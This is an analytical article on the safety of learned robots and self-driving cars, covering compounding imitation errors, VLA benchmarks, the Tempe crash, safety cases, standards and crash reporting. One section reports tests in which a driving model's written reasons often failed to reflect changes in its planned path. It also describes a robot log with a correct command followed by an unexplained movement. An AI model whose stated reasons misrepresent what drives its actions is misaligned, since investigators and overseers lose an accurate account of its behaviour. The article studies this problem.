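A robot trained by imitation learns what to do in the situations its demonstrator encountered. A small mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Closed-loop tests of driving software can reveal the same drift.

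Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the demonstrator encounters, the robot chooses a different action with probability e. Nothing limits its errors elsewhere. The total expected cost then satisfies

cost of robot <= cost of demonstrator + e*T^2

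Each of the T steps has at most a probability e of containing the first mistake, and that mistake can spoil at most T steps. Multiplying these gives e\*T^2. For a robot that never recovers, the exact expected number of spoiled steps is

sum over t from 1 to T of (1 - (1 - e)^t), or about e*T^2/2 when e*T is small

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The robot attempts the task, and the demonstrator labels the situations it reaches with the action they would have taken. Developers add these labels to the training data, retrain the robot and repeat. Roughly, the extra cost then grows as

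u*e*T

Here e is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts correctly afterwards. The result assumes the model can learn to keep e low, and leaves out a term that shrinks with enough rounds of training.

For example, a robot might act ten times a second and make a mistake once in 1,000 steps. The last column assumes the robot has learned to recover, so each mistake spoils only five steps.

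| Length of task | Chance of at least one mistake | Spoiled steps if it never recovers | Spoiled steps if it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (200 steps) | 18% | 19 | 1 |
| 40 seconds (400 steps) | 33% | 71 | 2 |
| 80 seconds (800 steps) | 55% | 250 | 4 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the damage if the robot can't recover from a mistake, but only doubles it if the robot can. Training the robot on its own mistakes doesn't help with an action that nobody could undo. If the robot drops the glass in the first second, all the remaining steps are spoiled, so u can be as large as T and the damage again grows with the square of the task's length.

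The quadratic bound is a worst case, and in many real tasks a small error does not cause failure. A robot hand that is a few millimetres off can still grasp a mug. But e is small only in conditions like those in training. If somebody knocks the camera out of position, every image changes and the robot may get almost every step wrong.

### Moving the camera and the objects

Researchers test this by changing the scene. The standard benchmark, LIBERO, simulates a robot arm doing household tasks. Models often score above 90%, but *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that they do so mostly by memorising which movements go with which training scenes. For example, a robot that has memorised where the bowl usually stands can succeed without locating it.

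*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) uses the same four sets of tasks but changes the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. It then measures the share of tasks that the robot completes. The models it tests include OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version. Two papers introduce newer methods and give results for them: *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May 2026) for MCF-Proto, and *ΔWAM* (October 2026) for the model of that name.

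| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% | – |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

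The newer models cope much better overall, but progress is uneven. ΔWAM succeeded in nearly all tests that changed the arm's starting position, yet it did worse than the older OpenVLA-OFT when the objects moved. It completed 87.8% of all test cases, 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5, the strongest earlier model in its comparison. That total is hard to reconcile with the separate scores, whose unweighted average would be only about 84% even with a perfect score on image noise. The total pools all the test cases, so for the figures to agree, relatively few cases could involve camera or layout changes.

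*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* explains why changes of viewpoint are difficult for VLAs. A VLA often describes movements in fixed directions relative to the room, so the same intention, such as reaching for the cup in front of the hand, can require different numbers when the geometry changes. If the model gets the direction wrong by 15 degrees, a hand that reaches 40 centimetres misses the cup by about 10 centimetres. MCF-Proto reduces this problem by expressing movements relative to a local frame derived from the current observation.

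A camera score can also overstate how well a model handles a changed view. Many robot arms carry a second camera on the wrist, and LIBERO-Plus leaves that camera's view unchanged. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) calls the wrist view a shortcut and blocks it in its own tests. In LIBERO-Plus, a variant of OpenVLA-OFT that appears to lack the wrist camera completed only 10.4% of tasks after a camera change, compared with 56.4% for the standard version. On a real robot, the wrist camera is a useful backup, as long as the same accident doesn't disturb both cameras.

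The score for wording is ambiguous for a different reason. A robot that ignores the instruction and guesses the task from the scene will do just as well when the wording changes. To rule this out, testers need to keep the scene the same and ask for a different task.

A model can have a good average score and still fail almost completely on one kind of change. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* ranked fourth of 14 on LIBERO-Plus and had the best score under image noise, at 88.1%. When the camera moved, its success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8%. *LIBERO-MOR*, published in November 2026, makes such drops easier to compare by measuring each model against its own performance in normal conditions.

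All of these benchmarks count completed tasks, so a robot that stops short of the bowl gets the same score as one that knocks it off the table. A robot whose failures are harmless could therefore be safer to work beside than a higher-scoring robot that fails violently.

### How reliably do the newest models read images?

Planners usually rely on general multimodal models, which have improved quickly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

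The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same models passed an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model that scored 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve every family when allowed several tries, so their main weakness was inconsistency.

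Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. That share depends partly on how many questions involve images, but extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text questions. A robot's planner that reasons for longer may therefore just continue from the same misreading.

The exam's error rates don't apply directly to ordinary kitchens or warehouses. It includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so it is harder than a random sample of easy questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do easily.

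Agents can correct some perception errors by taking more steps to examine an image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models working alone with the same models working as agents, which can take dozens of steps on a task. On 387 tasks, pooled over four pairs of models and agents, the agents misidentified objects or people in 147 cases, down from 181 for the models alone, and misjudged size, distance or fit in 105, down from 137. But they mistook overlap in a flat picture for alignment in space almost as often, in 101 cases compared with 102. A robot arm guided by that mistake could aim well in front of the cup it is reaching for. Extra steps also didn't guarantee success. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running the Opus 5 model, took a median of 81 steps on tasks it got wrong and 67 on those it got right.

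In some spatial tests, the best models now beat people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests understanding of where objects are after something in a scene has moved. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as left and right, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions involving a distance threshold, such as whether one object is near another, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. People did worst when a movement changed the right answer, often because they failed to update their picture of the scene, so replacing a model with a human supervisor would not remove this kind of error.

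### What the newest robots can do

In its own tests, Anthropic found that general-purpose language models' success at directing robots depended heavily on how the two were connected. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. They could not control humanoid robots without such a controller, although newer models had improved.

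Google DeepMind also puts a planner on top of a learned controller. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced what the company calls its most capable VLA. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apptronik's humanoid robots used the model to sort metal brackets into containers at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, succeeding 96% of the time. A separate reasoning model managed the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

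This is a strong result on working production lines, but its precision is unknown. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the tasks took. If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 87% and 99%. With 480 out of 500, the range would be 94% to 97%. At the observed failure rate of about one attempt in 25, a robot making one attempt a minute would fail about every 25 minutes.

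In a factory, the consequences of failures matter more than how many there are. A dropped bracket delays work by a few seconds, and a factory robot can often stop when its confidence is low. A car at 70 mph can't stop safely in an instant, and a humanoid halfway through a step may fall over if its motors cut out. The 96% figure also doesn't separate perception errors from poor grips, so we can't tell how many failures began with a misread image.

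### Does end-to-end learning remove the Tempe error?

The Tempe crash seems a good argument for end-to-end learning, because a network that processes several recent images together has no rule for discarding an object's history when its category changes. The network's input would have shown Herzberg moving steadily towards the car's lane throughout, and it could have learned to slow down for that movement without classifying her as a pedestrian or a bicycle.

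This argument is right about the specific rule, but a network may not use the information in its input. A network trained on drives in which people rarely cross mid-block could learn to predict that they will stay out of the road, and so reproduce Uber's assumption even though nobody wrote it. In the LIBERO-Plus results, for example, OpenVLA failed almost completely when the camera moved, even though it converts images directly into movements with no hand-written categories in between.

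Learned systems still have internal interfaces between perception and action. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* traces a gap in robustness to how the signal from the vision-language model reaches the part that chooses actions, rather than to the model itself. So a network can contain a good representation of the scene and still act badly. Planners that send written commands to a controller reintroduce an explicit interface, with a much larger vocabulary than Uber's.

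Removing interfaces makes it harder to investigate a crash and fix the fault behind it. Uber's software recorded categories and predicted paths, whereas a VLA would leave investigators thousands of numbers with no fixed meaning. Uber's engineers could also find and change the faulty rule. When the fault lies in a network's training, developers can add examples and retrain, but they have no single line of code to correct and may introduce errors elsewhere.

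Investigators can test which parts of the input affected a learned system's movement by running the network again with one thing changed. For example, they could remove the bicycle from the Tempe images and check whether the planned path changes. They need the exact images, the other inputs and the same version of the network. If the model starts from random numbers, they also need those numbers or many repeated runs. Whether the developer saved the inputs depends on data-recording rules.

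Developers can also train a network to output objects and predicted paths alongside its movements. This would give investigators a record similar to Uber's. But unless the network's movements depend on these outputs, it could label a pedestrian correctly and still drive as if the road were empty.

### Does the stated reason match the movement?

A model's written reasons can help locate an error, since anyone can read them. In an example from *Do You See Me* (2025), a model had to count the dots in certain boxes. It wrote down a count for each box and added them up to 7, but the correct answer was 4. The addition was right, so the researchers could trace the mistake to what the model had read from the picture. The same misreading also led it to answer a reasoning question about the picture incorrectly.

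The reason an embodied agent writes for a movement may be unrelated to the movement itself. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests of the driving model Alpamayo R1, the planned path tended to change more when the written reason also changed, which is some evidence that the two are linked.

The link between the model's stated reasons and its paths was weak, though. In heavy fog, large changes in the path were 13.5 percentage points more common than changes in the reason. So in at least 13.5% of scenes, the model planned a substantially different path but gave the same reason as before. Some of these reasons may still have been true, because a reason like "slowing for the car ahead" fits many paths. But in those scenes, an investigator who had only the written reasons would find no sign that the fog had affected the plan.

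A correlation also can't show that the reason produced the movement. Fog could alter both separately, for instance by changing image features that feed into each. To test for cause, researchers would have to replace the written reason while keeping the images the same. If the text changes from "the road is clear" to "a pedestrian is crossing" and the planned path stays the same, the text has little influence on the movement. If the car brakes, the text does influence the movement, and a wrong description could make the car brake when no one is crossing.

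In a robot with a separate planner, the written command influences the movement because the controller receives it as an input, but the controller may still not follow it. If the controller has memorised which movement goes with which scene, as *LIBERO-PRO* suggests many models have, it could receive the command "pick up the knife by the handle" and repeat the grasp it learned for a spoon. The planner's log would then contain a correct description and a sensible command, followed by a movement that neither explains. Investigators would need to compare the log with the camera images and recorded joint positions to find where the error began.

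## What would a system-level safety case have to show?

A robot can make a dangerous movement even when its planner gives a sensible command, so evidence that each part works doesn't show that the whole machine is safe. Developers try to show overall safety with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) ties each safety case to a given system in a given environment, so a case for daytime driving in Phoenix doesn't cover driving on a snowy night in Boston.

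In a 2021 slide deck, Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, traces the safety case to the official inquiry into the 1988 explosion and fire that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. The British defence industry adopted safety cases in the 1990s, and the railways followed.

### A safety case for one claim

A claim is a statement that could be false. Evidence includes test results, design documents and field data. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a fact that would disprove the claim or undermine the argument for it.

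Nobody could defend the claim "the vehicle does not hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk" as worded, because a person can step out a metre in front of a moving car. A usable version adds conditions, for example that the car is on a mapped route at no more than 45 mph and that the pedestrian is in view long enough for the car to stop. That version would cover the Tempe crash, because Elaine Herzberg was in view for 5.6 seconds and Uber's car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop.

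The argument could be that the self-driving software avoids the pedestrian, which requires that A, B and C below all hold. If the software fails, D or E has to prevent the collision.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What Tempe showed |
|---|---|---|
| A. The software detects the pedestrian early enough | Detection distances by day and night, including for people pushing bicycles | Supported: it detected her about 350 feet away |
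| B. It predicts that the pedestrian will cross | Staged and recorded crossings away from crosswalks, including some where the category changes | Defeated: it dropped her tracking history and never predicted the crossing |
| C. It brakes as soon as it registers a hazard | Timed braking tests, including late detections | Defeated: it withheld braking for a second, then planned a gradual slowdown |
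| D. A separate system brakes if the software fails | Tests at the same speeds with both systems running | Defeated: Uber had switched off Volvo's system |
| E. The operator brakes if both fail | Reaction times, and video of operators late in their shifts | Defeated: she was looking at her phone, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |

Most of the evidence against B to E existed before the crash. Uber's design rules contradicted B, C and D, and its records of operators breaking the phone ban should have cast doubt on E. A reviewer with access to these documents could have rejected the argument before anyone was hurt.

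Good evidence can also be too narrow to establish a claim. If Uber had left Volvo's system on, it might have cited the Euro NCAP test in which a similar Volvo avoided hitting an adult pedestrian at up to 37 mph. That result would not have established D for a car travelling at 44 mph.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers faults such as a broken sensor cable or a software crash in the brake controller. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. For the most serious hazards, random hardware failures should cause the dangerous event less than once in 100 million hours of operation.

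A car could meet that target and still repeat the Tempe crash, in which the system reported no faults and worked as designed. Koopman makes a similar point about the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

ISO 21448 covers hazards of this sort, which arise when nothing is broken but the design can't handle a situation, or when people misuse the system in predictable ways. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as a person pushing a bicycle in the dark. They can then change the design or keep the vehicle out of those conditions. They also have to search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet, which is harder. Uber had already thought of midblock crossings and trained its operators to expect them.

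ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with machine learning. For claim B, a developer following it would check whether the training data contain enough people pushing bicycles at night, and whether the test data are separate from the training data. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing a whole Level 3 or Level 4 driving system.

UL 4600 covers the whole safety argument, including maintenance and the organisation that runs the vehicles. It lists what a safety case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate. Wagner and Carlan write that safety cases have become best practice since UL 4600 appeared in 2020, though their company, Edge Case Research, helped develop it. In 2019, the NTSB expected the standard, then a draft, to focus on finished Level 4 and 5 products and to offer no comprehensive guidance on testing.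 Uber's car, an unfinished system with a supervisor on board, would have fallen outside that focus.

### Examining one braking command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map which people and machines control which others. For each command, they then work out how it could be unsafe and what might make it so.

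The table applies this to a single command from a car's software to its brakes, "brake hard for the object ahead".

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | The Ford in Philadelphia hits a stopped car without braking |
| It gives it when braking is dangerous | A car brakes for a phantom obstacle with a truck close behind |
| It gives it too late | Uber's software waits a second before deciding whether to brake |
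| It ends it too soon | Cruise's car stops with a pedestrian underneath and sets off again a twentieth of a second later |

To explain the late command, analysts would examine the assumptions built into the software and those made by its designers and the operator. In Tempe, they would have found that the software discarded tracking history, and that the system was designed to rely on the operator during a delay without alerting her. These causes suggest requiring the software to keep an object's positions when its category changes, and to alert the operator when the delay starts rather than when it ends.

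A search for broken components would have missed all of this. But STPA is limited by the analysts' imagination. If nobody on the team asks about a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, the analysis will leave that case out. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### When safeguards fail together

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, with a probability for each. All the probabilities in this example are invented except one, which is a share of time taken from the Tempe investigation.

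Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its perception, its separate automatic emergency braking (AEB) and its human supervisor all fail. In encounters where the car has to brake, perception fails 0.1% of the time and each of the others fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of a collision is

0.001 * 0.1 * 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000 encounters.

Now suppose that 10% of encounters happen in the dark, which makes all three worse.

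| Safeguard | Fails in the dark | Fails in daylight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.82% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| AEB | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Supervisor | 28% | 8% | 10% |

The averages haven't changed, but the multiplication has to be done separately for each condition:

0.1 * (0.0082 * 0.55 * 0.28) + 0.9 * (0.0002 * 0.05 * 0.08) = 0.000127

The car now hits someone about once in 7,900 encounters, nearly 13 times the rate in the first calculation, and 99% of those collisions happen in the dark. A developer who measured each safeguard separately would not discover this, even if every measurement were accurate.

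A shared design assumption has a similar effect. Suppose that once in every 10,000 encounters, a pedestrian does something that the designers of all three safeguards assumed would never happen, and all three fail. Adding this to the original one collision per 100,000 encounters gives about 11 per 100,000. Making the AEB ten times as reliable would only reduce that to about 10, because the shared assumption causes nearly all of the collisions.

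Uber had switched off AEB in Tempe, so that safeguard's chance of failing was 100%. If the supervisor fails 34% of the time, the share of the trip that the Tempe operator spent looking down, the chance of a collision is 0.001 * 1 * 0.34, or about one in 2,900. This figure assumes an average pedestrian. For a person whose movements the software nearly always predicts wrongly, the supervisor is the only remaining safeguard, and the chance of a collision is about one in three.

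A safety case that multiplies failure rates needs evidence that the failures are independent. Developers could run all the safeguards on the same night-time scenes and count how often they fail together. Volvo's system would have been only partly independent of Uber's, because both relied on cameras that darkness affects.

### How many miles are enough?

A developer could try to avoid these arguments by driving a very long way without killing anyone. If a system causes r deaths per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(-rn). For that chance to be below 5%, n must be at least

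n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r

US roads have recently had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a system has a lower death rate, a company would need to drive it about 250 million miles without a death, and each death would increase the miles needed.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

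Small improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. If a system really were 20% safer than the average, it would typically take about 4.5 billion miles to show that it was safer at all.

Uber's test record fell far short of this. The NTSB found that its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If those were all full loops of 11.2 miles, they came to 560,000 miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would support only a claim of less than one death per 187,000 miles, an upper limit nearly 450 times the national average death rate. Operators could also take over, so the record didn't measure the software alone.

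The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. A fleet driving, say, 5 million miles a week would take almost a year to reach 250 million, and its developer would probably have changed the software many times by then. Strictly, those miles are evidence about the old versions, so the developer needs a further argument that the new one is at least as safe.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give useful results sooner. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

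| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

(Waymo gives the differences as totals and percentages for the first three rows, and the counts follow from them.)

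Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. For the human figures, it uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

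Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, but it published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count could also be slightly low, because Waymo uses police reports to identify serious crashes and marks a case "unknown" when it can't get one.

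A more important criticism is that the comparison group includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. Waymo would prefer to add a comparison with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The result would probably still hold. Even if those drivers had only a quarter as many serious crashes as the current comparison group, Waymo's three would be about 80% fewer. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised other limits, including that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results also don't cover snow, because these areas get so little.

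In a September 2026 statement, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the estimated difference in injury crashes and assumes one injured person per crash, so "at least" overstates its certainty. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

The record is strong evidence that these cars, on these streets, injure fewer people than human drivers do. It doesn't show that they have no recurring defect, because a fleet whose cars repeatedly drag pedestrians could still have a low average injury rate. Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over Waymo's mileage, the same defect would cause about 3 to 27 such crashes. If every one caused a serious injury, and the fleet otherwise matched Waymo's record, it would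 have had 6 to 30 serious crashes, still 48% to 90% fewer than human drivers.

Some defects don't affect the average crash rate. For example, a robotaxi can repeatedly pass loading school buses without adding to the crash count, as long as it doesn't touch anyone. Waymo uses a safety case, rather than the crash-rate comparison, to decide whether its cars are safe enough to release. It then uses crash data to check that decision.

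### Uber's missing safety management

Someone has to be responsible for the claims in a safety case and check whether they still hold. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. According to the NTSB, the head of operations filled that role as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

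The NTSB compared Uber's self-driving division with a safety management system, an approach common in aviation that sets safety policies, assesses risks, checks that precautions work and trains staff to take part. Uber fell short on all four. It also failed to follow its own drug-testing policy, which required tests before employment, at random and after crashes. The Tempe operator never took one, even after the crash. Impairment played no part in the crash, but the lapse matters because a safety case might have cited the policy as evidence.

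Uber commissioned an outside review and set up a separate safety department with an experienced head. It expected to have a full safety management system by 2024, but it sold its self-driving division to Aurora before then.

Quartz reported that on 16 July 2019 Uber announced what it called the industry's first safety case for self-driving vehicles. Uber had published a framework, which sets out the claims a developer should support. A completed safety case would also need the evidence. Thomas (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that Uber had published goals without explaining how safe is safe enough or what evidence would show it, and wanted to see one hard goal worked through in detail. Claim B would have been a good choice, because Uber had already rerun the Tempe crash with new software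 and could have explained what else it needed to test.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People trying to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has long criticised safety cases for this reason, and prefers methods that start by looking for ways a system could cause harm.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case comes from military aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Royal Air Force had a recent safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified the fire hazard. An official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had widely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

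Independent review can fail, though defenders of safety cases reply that it allows someone to challenge the argument. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), British guidance for testing self-driving vehicles, has a separate edition for reviewers. But the Nimrod's independent adviser approved its safety case without checking it properly. Reviewers also tend to examine procedures, which can be sound even when individual decisions are wrong. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance programme followed industry best practice, yet an agent in that programme wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

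Defeaters are more useful if developers have to state them in advance. For claim B, a developer could commit to withdrawing the claim if the software loses a nearby pedestrian's tracking history more than once in 10,000 encounters. Uber could have calculated that rate from its logs. Setting the limit before collecting the data makes it harder to explain away a bad result, although the developer still chooses which defeaters to list.

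Field data can update the safety case after release, but they can't replace testing and analysis beforehand because they come too late for the people hurt in the first crash. A fix also needs new evidence that it works. In Waymo's school bus recall, violations continued after the update. Developers likewise need new evidence that a system can detect when its cameras are blinded if they change the camera or deploy in a new city, since that ability may not carry over.

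None of these replies removes the bias, but the bias is a stronger objection to relying on a safety case alone than to writing one. Uber had no written safety argument that anyone could challenge. STPA can also identify defeaters that a developer looking for reassurance would miss.

### What regulators require in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, monitor their vehicles in use and show that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the framework.

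The rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This approach suits a problem like Tempe's, because a car could pass a fixed set of crosswalk tests and still fail to predict a midblock crossing. It also depends heavily on assessors' judgment, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

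UN News reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, so even Waymo's crash comparison would need further argument to show that its system meets it.

The forum adopted a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and European Union members, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also covers the United States and China but takes effect only through national law. This difference in legal effect may be why sources disagree about the start date. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

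China is drafting mandatory standards for Level 3 and 4 systems that build on the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In the United States, the UN vote alone doesn't require manufacturers to submit a safety case to NHTSA. In 2019, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

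### Robots without a fixed task

A safety case covers a stated use, which is hard to specify for a robot that might load a dishwasher and later help someone out of a chair. The multimodal models that control such robots also provide weak evidence of safety. Some fail at most of their tasks when a camera moves, which would invalidate any claim that depends on the model behaving well in a new room.

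A safety case can rely on limits that hold whatever the model does. Suppose a separate safety scanner stops a robot arm whenever a person comes too close. If the scanner and brakes take 0.5 seconds in total to stop the arm, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm can move 0.3 metres before it stops, the scanner has to react when the person is at least 1.1 metres away. Engineers can test the scanner and brakes without understanding the model.

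The approach works well for a factory arm, but it covers fewer of the dangers in a home. A robot that has to hand someone a cup of tea can't stop a metre away. A humanoid can't always stop safely either, because it may fall on someone.

Work on broader methods has begun. The University of York has published guidance on building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments, which applies to robots as well as vehicles. ISO has been drafting a safety standard for robots that must actively balance. From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment of certain safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. That rule covers a component that stops a robot's arm, for example, but doesn't require an argument that a general-purpose robot is safe in everything its owner might ask it to do. No company appears to have published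 such an argument in full.

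## What must an incident report contain for a failure to be traced?

Developers can correct a safety case only if they learn how their systems fail, and regulators learn of failures largely from developers. In the United States, companies report crashes under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order (SGO). These reports have prompted investigations, including the one into Tesla's crashes in poor visibility. But they contain little about what a car's software detected or decided, and carmakers don't always find out about the crashes they are supposed to report.

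### What companies have to report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to companies that NHTSA names, including carmakers, equipment suppliers and robotaxi operators. They must report a crash on a US public road if a Level 2 system or an automated driving system (ADS) was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

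| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs a tow, with none of the results above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Other property damage above $1,000, or any damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

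The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't confirmed the details. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The narrative matters most for tracing a failure because it is where a company would explain what the software did.

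The previous version of the order required a report of the most serious crashes within one day and an update on the tenth day. The 2025 amendment replaced these with the five-day deadline and dropped the requirement to report Level 2 crashes whose only qualifying result was a tow. The NTSB's 2026 report on the Ford crashes still lists these as reportable, but the order's text requires reports of tow-only crashes only for ADS. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticised NHTSA for scaling back the requirements. If a Level 2 car fails to detect a barrier and hits it slowly enough that nobody is hurt, the manufacturer may no longer have to report it, although the same error at 70 mph could kill someone.

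The order changed little in 2026. In May, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting reports in the current form for three more years from the 106 companies then covered (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to add near misses or miles driven to the reports, explaining that the order is an early warning that helps it choose which crashes to investigate.

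### How Cruise left out the dragging

By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm's report that Cruise published. Employees briefed NHTSA by video call that morning without mentioning the dragging, and a technical problem interrupted the part of the crash video that showed it. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video later that day. But it left the dragging out of the written report it filed that afternoon, although the form called for "post-crash details". Its ten-day report also omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in an update on 3 November, a month after the crash. Its owner, General Motors, had urged it to do so, according to Smith in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*.

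The law firm concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the video and letting it "speak for itself". But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and meet conditions for three years, after which it could avoid prosecution.

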